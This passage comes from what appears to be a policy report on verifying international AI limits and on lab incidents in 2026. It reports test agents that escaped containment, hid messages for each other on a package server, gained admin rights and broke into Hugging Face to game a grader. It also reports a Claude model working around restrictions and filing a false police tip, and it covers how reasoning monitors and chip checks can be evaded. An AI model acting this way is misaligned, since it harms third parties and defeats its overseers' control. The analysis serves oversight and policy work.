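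An example shows how quickly it might have to fall. Suppose a model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which the largest runs have probably exceeded. Each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice.

1. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.
2. Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by that figure gives about 32,000 chips.
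3. If efficiency improves threefold a year, developers can get the same result after three years with 27 times less compute, or about 1,200 chips.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and the true rate is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and also found a median of about tenfold, but its individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as unreliable. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found only about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* based its estimate partly on subjective weights for different levels of ability,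 and a high estimate supports MIRI's case for very low thresholds.

| Improvement each year | Basis | Chips needed for 90 days, three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 7,800 |
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 4,000 |
| 3-fold | The assumption above | 1,200 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 32 |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | Less than one (one chip for 23 days) |
| 60-fold | MIRI | Less than one (one chip for about 13 days) |

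After three years, inspectors would be looking for a small data centre at the threefold rate, or about four servers at Ho's best guess.

The arithmetic probably understates what a cheat would need, because some improvements work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Ho cites, compares an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in a tiny training run and 26 in one thirty times as large. A group with only a few servers would miss much of that gain. Ho also thinks much of the progress came from better training data, some of it generated by other models, so a cheat might need access to a strong model first. An agreement that slowed research would slow these improvements too. But even at the low end of Ho's range, the number of chips needed falls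 by seven-eighths in three years, so no fixed threshold would last long.

### Checking declared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a state declares follows the rules, and that the state is not doing undeclared large-scale computing. The table shows how ready the main methods are, combining the assessments in that paper, in Ansari, and in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

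| Check | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and power records | Exist already, for commercial reasons | Miss developers that own their chips |
| On-site inspection | Already in use for exports | Takes many staff, and owners can stage a scene |
| Locating a chip by timing its replies | Could start within about a year | Little use while chips are in transit or storage |
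| International register of chips | Needs engineering but no new science | Chips that smugglers have already moved |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Need little preparation | Depend on how loyal the accomplices are |
| Proof of what a training run did | Research stage | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | Research stage | Older chips don't have them |
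| Training that starts only when several governments sign | No prototype | One government could stall everyone |

A register like the one Belfield proposed would track each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. A trusted server would confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, a small fraction of the price of the chips.

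Physical inspection is well established, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment describes dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, replacing machines the men had already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as a local law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials in advance and test whether the equipment works. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back a particular chip, which an owner with only a dummy server couldn't do.

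These checks take people and money. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They propose that the bureau accredit private auditors. This would provide more people to do the checks, but an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, so the bureau would need to check the auditors as well.

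Inspectors can detect a diversion by asking to see a random sample of chips. If *M* of the *N* chips on a register have been secretly diverted, the chance that a randomly chosen chip is missing is *M*/*N*, and the chance that *n* requests find no missing chip is about (1 − *M*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 90% chance of finding at least one therefore takes about 2.3 × *N*/*M* requests. With 20 million chips on the register, inspectors would need about 1,400 requests to detect the diversion of 32,000 chips, which a modest agency could manage. They would need about 38,000 requests if 1,200 chips were missing, and 1.4 million if 32 were. Better training methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs to divert, so they increase the number of random checks required even when the register is perfect.

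### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector who has found every chip still has to find out what the owners are using them for. Software can already recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests that Ansari cites. The conditions in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tried the method against an owner who disguises the work.

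Stronger evidence would come from records of the training. The developer would save the model's weights at intervals and log which data it used in between. An inspector could pick an interval at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at its start, and check whether that produces the next copy. The records would be hard to fake, because each copy has to follow from the one before. But the inspector would need access to the weights and data, which are a company's most valuable secrets and might interest a foreign intelligence service. Researchers therefore want to do the checking on a small cluster that both sides have inspected and can guard together.

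Other designs are meant to collect evidence without requiring trust in either side's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's connection to the outside world. The record would show how the owner used a declared cluster but would contain no information about a hidden one.

Chips could also keep their own records. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. Even the shorter estimate adds up to five and a half years, and by then, at the threefold rate, the training run in the example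 would need fewer than 80 chips. The threshold might therefore be useless before the meters were common enough to enforce it.

Baker and colleagues hope to compensate for these weaknesses by combining six largely independent layers: features built into chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A cheat would have to defeat all of them. But they expect cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, so an agreement signed soon would depend mostly on the other three.

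### Finding hidden sites

Satellites work well for finding the largest data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

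The training run in the example would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about 13 months at the threefold rate, or six months at Ho's. A violator willing to train for a year instead of 90 days could already do it with about 8,000 chips. Electricity records would help a little, since an AI cluster draws power steadily day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, and other businesses have similar patterns of power use.

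They also roughly estimate the most that someone could hide. They expect that tracing the easier cases among the chips without a known owner would still leave about a million unaccounted for. That is about thirty times as many as the example needs, although the chips are probably scattered among many owners. They conclude that inspectors can't rule out a carefully concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

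Of the three jobs, finding hidden chips becomes impossible first. Tracking new chips and watching declared ones should remain possible for longer. This is a good argument for starting a register early, even before governments agree on any limit. If every new chip is registered, the hidden stock can't grow much, and the chips in it will age.

Even if satellites miss a secret data centre, one of the builders, engineers or suppliers it needs might reveal it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so others might notice if a government recruited several of them into a secret programme. But informers can come forward late, as the defector from Biopreparat did.

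Military sites are the hardest case. A government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into a classified data centre even if it has nothing forbidden there. A treaty could count the refusal as a breach, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but the other members would still have to guess what was inside. Intelligence agencies might know more, but they are often reluctant to reveal how they found out, and other countries may not believe them.

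### The comparison with nuclear verification

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each category, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. For example, an international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Weaker systems did worse, and under one of them the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to find Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Baker acknowledges that the strong systems have faced few attempts to cheat, and that undiscovered violations would not be in the record.

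He considers three obstacles to similar checks on AI chips: secrecy, cost, and the lack of precedent. He thinks that, with preparation, none would be worse than the problems negotiators overcame in nuclear arms control. Researchers would have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the models on them, and governments would have to set up a limited system early that they could expand when they had the political will. Nuclear inspections grew this way. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.

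Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI chips would directly cost at most ten times as much as nuclear inspections, and perhaps less than nuclear inspections. The atomic agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year, and he cited estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, many of them without advanced AI chips. Using assumptions chosen to make the AI figure high, he estimated that interruptions to data centres would cost 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections.

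But these figures hold only if a serious violation needs at least 10,000 chips for a year. Inspectors must examine more chips as the number needed for a violation falls. At 1,200 chips the burden would be about eight times as high as Baker estimated, and at 32 more than 300 times as high, before counting the more frequent visits that shorter runs would require. His conclusion is plausible for the next few years, but it weakens the longer governments wait, unless they also slow the improvement in training methods. That would mean restricting research, which is much harder to inspect than a building.

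### Dangerous work without one large cluster

A developer can divide a training run among several sites, each too small to attract attention. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly, but newer methods need far less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody knows whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. Barnett suggests that a treaty could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled violator might disguise it.

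Copying is a more serious problem, because it can make the original training run irrelevant. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that running it can take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. A state that trained a forbidden model and later promised to delete it could not prove that it had kept no copy. Barnett therefore argues that governments should stop dangerous models before developers train them. Once someone had copied or published the weights, a body would have to monitor nearly every cluster able to run the model.

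A rule on training runs also misses gains from post-training and from longer computation on each answer. Ansari notes that adapting a finished model usually takes less than 1% of the compute of its original training. A company could also train a large model above the threshold, keep it private, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that complied with the rule. Inspectors would catch this if they could see every large run, but they would need separate rules for improvements made after training.

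Recursive self-improvement might widen the gap. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models a developer whose AI does a growing share of its research while its staff and chips stay the same. Progress speeds up on its own in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability that it will happen, and the rate at which AI becomes more efficient is by far the largest source of his uncertainty. His model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could slow the process. But if he is right that such a speed-up is possible, a company could advance quickly with chips that inspectors had already counted, and inspectors who relied only on a chip register would have no warning.

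Given these limits, inspectors in the next few years could probably detect a large training run at a declared site and make a large secret run difficult and risky. They could not give much assurance about small clusters or models that already exist.

### What happens after a violation

A body that detects a forbidden training run may have less than 90 days to stop it. Trade restrictions are the mildest response, but they usually work slowly. The sanctions on North Korea that China and Russia supported, for example, came too late. Restrictions may still deter a country that depends on foreign trade, if its government expects others to impose them quickly. They are much less likely to stop the United States or China, whose trading partners would suffer too.

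Denying a country chips is a more precise penalty, and the United States already uses it against China. Ansari cites Belfield's judgement that American controls have mostly succeeded in limiting the spread of the best chips, despite some smuggling. But denial only affects future purchases, so a violator keeps the chips it already has. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict controls backfire by pushing the rival to develop its own industry. Hatz reports the objection that a club of advanced countries controlling the supply would make the world more unequal, as critics have long said of the nuclear regime.

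Engineers have proposed chips that need a regularly renewed licence to work properly. In one version, a chip whose licence expires slows to 1% of its normal speed. This could stop a run within days, but nobody has built such a system that could withstand a hostile government. Few countries would want to buy essential equipment that a foreign power could switch off. Some designers would therefore require a majority of a group of governments to approve switching the chips off, which would reassure buyers but could delay the decision.

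*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets out "mutual assured AI malfunction", which is based on the threat of sabotage. The threat is meant to work without anyone's consent and needs no inspectorate or treaty, which is its main attraction when governments distrust one another. As Hatz explains, the strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue groups, and for making the United States more competitive.

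Critics reply that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. With AI, a state would have to act before its rival succeeded, when it might not know how close the rival was. It could strike too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. A rival could also spread its work over several sites or keep copies of its models, so that an attack delayed the project without ending it. Supporters can answer that a delay may be enough to reopen negotiations. They can also answer that a project on the scale of today's largest data centres would be hard to hide, although this is less convincing for projects that use fewer chips.

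Inspections could make such a threat less dangerous by reducing the chance that a state attacks because of a false alarm. They would also give rivals an accurate list of data centres to attack, so a government that expects sabotage has good reason to keep its most important sites off the register. Soviet leaders had similar reason to fear in 1946 that American inspectors would identify targets.

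## 2026: Incidents at the laboratories and the developers' call for pacing

Because there was no international inspectorate and little American law beyond disclosure rules, the leading AI companies mostly had to police themselves in 2026. They withheld a model they considered dangerous, paused training at some cost, and let outside assessors into their offices. One of them also lost control of its agents for about eight weeks before its leaders understood what was happening.

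### From a withheld model to a breach

On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. Anthropic gave a preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend and enough to justify caution, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

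On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a worldwide mechanism to pause AI development. It said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Five days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The release was consistent with Anthropic's argument that one company achieves little by stopping alone, but also with a simple wish to sell the model. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls three days after the release.

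The July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, began inside OpenAI's tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computers. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, inside isolated virtual machines. It left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers, to see the most the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and get onto the internet.

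The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message on the package server | Nobody noticed |
| Late May | Reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not grasp its significance |
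| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | On-call staff received an alert and decided not to stop the test |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the server, then regained their message board and internet access after its repair | Security staff rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face with exposed credentials and unknown software flaws | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July |
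| 19–21 July | Gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research network | OpenAI received an alert, began stopping the tests, traced the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

According to Nolan, Hugging Face had contained the intruders and reported them to law enforcement days before OpenAI realised they were its own agents. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They had also broken into a customer's application running on Modal, another company's service.

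The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer, which they had worked out from published code. They carried on because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents that came across the messages declined to take part.

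A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the intrusion. The American framework for reviewing models before release would therefore not have covered the prototype. In its first disclosure on 21 July and in later updates, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to check its findings.

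### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its one request, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories say this is needed because companies could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, which is again a prisoner's dilemma.

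The statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. It proposes no speed limit or institution, and it leaves open what would justify using the tools and who would decide. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, called the request "vague". Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the commutes it might offer. Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the statement, replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded one.

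He is probably right about the signatures. But the signers of the 1974 Berg letter gave up the particular experiments it named, while the AI developers asked a government to prepare for restraint without committing themselves to any.

Even so, the statement may have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to make it common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, what companies expect of one another can determine whether they race. A public list of a rival's senior scientists who want the option to slow down could change those expectations, though a promise to slow down would change them more.

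### Who signed, and what their employers could gain

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. Of these, 267 withheld their names. The total reached 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

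OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that its research pointed to the same need. Neither endorsement included a promise to slow down.

The signatories were a small minority of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening that compared signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn, which put the share who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough, because the headcounts include people in sales and recruitment, and some of the Google signatories worked outside DeepMind. Many employees may also have agreed without signing, or never have seen the statement, so the count does not show whether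 most staff agreed. The senior names do show that some of the people who run the research were concerned.

The seventy signatories who added public comments disagreed about a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought coordination to slow the race was necessary for survival, and his colleague Micah Carroll wanted to be ready for an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while competitors advanced. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put AI in the hands of a few. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wrote that rules covering only public models could push the strongest capabilities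 into private systems. His warning came a week after the disclosure that an unreleased model had broken into another company.

Their employers also had commercial reasons to support pacing. A limit on speed favours whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had already paused some training after the breach, and would lose less ground if its rivals had to pause as well.

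But a real limit would also be expensive for them, while supporting the request cost them nothing. Investors had paid for rapid growth, and Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

### Amodei's plan

Within two months, Amodei (2026) went beyond preparation, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should already be slowing the rate at which they improve their models, though not halting training. He believed that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet.

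Amodei said that he had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought researchers could now use an extra year or two to study how current models go wrong, and that this would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and examine its training. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
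2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step may require a government's permission. A company can lawfully restrain itself, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, which exists partly to prevent such agreements. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

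Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and particularly to giving the head of the leading company so much influence over the rules. In November, Amodei (2026) partly answered this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier. He still rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

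### Pauses that no law required

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the part of post-training that rewards good results) on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the breach and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. OpenAI also delayed Astra and put its largest planned training run on hold.

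OpenAI then introduced stricter monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) reported that the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the breach. Fortune also noted research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour.

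The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A rival without the monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI therefore bore the added cost of caution while a close competitor carried on. In race models, companies try to avoid this situation.

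The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had again gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

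These pauses are good evidence that a private company will sometimes give up time and money for safety, but weaker evidence that it will do so before something goes wrong, because an incident preceded each one.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access like that of its employees. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

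Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope. A team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect deception and cheating. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication, but Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the terms fell short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised on 12 September.

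The main advantage of working inside a company is that assessors can see models during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has an interest in making this argument, but it is right about this case.

Anthropic compared its assessors to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners represent a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, while the AI assessors work at the companies' invitation and cannot stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Short pilots also leave gaps, because assessors who arrive after signs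 of a problem appear may learn of it only from the company.

Outside auditing may soon extend to more companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" under the voluntary accord (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

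### Late detection and repeated incidents

OpenAI admits that it should have acted earlier on some of the warning signs. It was already monitoring written reasoning in many training runs but not in these tests, and one team had information that did not reach the people who had to decide. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the first unauthorised internet access, someone with no stake in finishing the tests could have asked questions in late May, although an outside inspector could also have missed the same signs.

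The company also decides whether its own rules apply. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the breach crossed that threshold. The pause in August was partial, and outsiders could not tell whether the company was keeping its promise or making a separate decision.

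In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

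In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

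The companies looked harder for incidents after July and published what they found, so more reports do not necessarily mean more incidents. They deserve credit for some of these disclosures. But OpenAI's second case of unauthorised internet access came within weeks of its new controls, so its first repairs were not enough.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

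The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had learned the company objected to the manner of communicating with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

All three had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and Wang had written in her comment that the world needed "a real slowdown option". This is hardly evidence that OpenAI punished them for signing, since about 330 of its employees, including senior executives, had signed by the first evening. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two accounts is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its remaining staff may now be more guarded with outside assessors, who depend on employees to tell them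 where to look. The protocols OpenAI published in November cover how employees talk with assessors and how disputes are resolved, which could make such conflicts less likely.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Both the July statement and Amodei's plan rest partly on the idea that AI is beginning to accelerate AI research. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the statement that models were doing more of the work every month, including designing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up the company's progress. In its June paper, Anthropic was more cautious about how far this could go. It wrote that Claude would remain a capable assistant unless it acquired better research judgement, and that it was "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods could provide that judgement, as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says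 slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model had scored above the trend, but DeepMind credited this to more computing power and greater investment by the company. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

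The two statements may be compatible. AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of them on coding, and AI makes the coding five times as fast. The project then takes 76 days, so research moves about 1.3 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 70 days, because researchers would have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

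AI can also contribute to progress while the trend stays steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might have slowed without AI's help. And Kavukcuoglu was speaking several weeks later, perhaps about newer work and with a broader meaning of self-improvement in mind. For the period it covers, the October report is still better evidence than the interview, because it contains measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was an executive judging his own products.

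The request in "Pacing the Frontier" does not depend on resolving this question, since governments would need to build the tools before any acceleration became dangerous. Amodei's call for an immediate slowdown depends on it much more, as would a legal speed limit on self-improvement. Each company now measures its own progress using its own method. Assessors with access to several companies could time the same research tasks with and without AI, and track how the difference changes.

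## 2026: How governments and the United Nations responded

"Pacing the Frontier," signed by employees, called on the US government to support an international effort. In September President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. Many other governments wanted stronger controls, but few of them have a frontier developer on their territory. The international bodies that governments had already created can study and discuss AI but cannot restrict it.

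### What the existing bodies may do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, set up a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. It summarises evidence but does not tell governments what to do. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

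The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who presented a preliminary report at a United Nations briefing just before the first conference. Both had publicly supported regulation before they joined, which may make sceptical governments slower to accept the panel's findings. The panel has worked quickly. In September it published an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their tests and broken into Hugging Face, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. But the panel has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, so it depends on what developers choose to disclose.

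The conference, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. China has supported both bodies from the start. Its deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called them "a significant step forward in global AI governance" (Ma 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu*).

China also has a project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which is planned to be based in Shanghai. The Chinese government said it would bring national rules and technical standards closer together and help developing countries use AI. Those aims resemble the work of a development agency or a standards body more than that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

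| Body | What it may do | Can it inspect or forbid? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess and publish evidence | No |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring governments, companies and others together once a year | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promote access to AI, and common rules and standards among states that join | Not under the plan China announced |
| UN Security Council | Discuss threats to peace, and impose duties on every state | In principle, but any of the five permanent members can veto a decision |

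In 2004 the Security Council ordered all states to pass laws that would keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could order them to license frontier AI in the same way, without a new treaty. But the United States and China both have a veto, so the Council could act only if the two countries that matter most had already agreed.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

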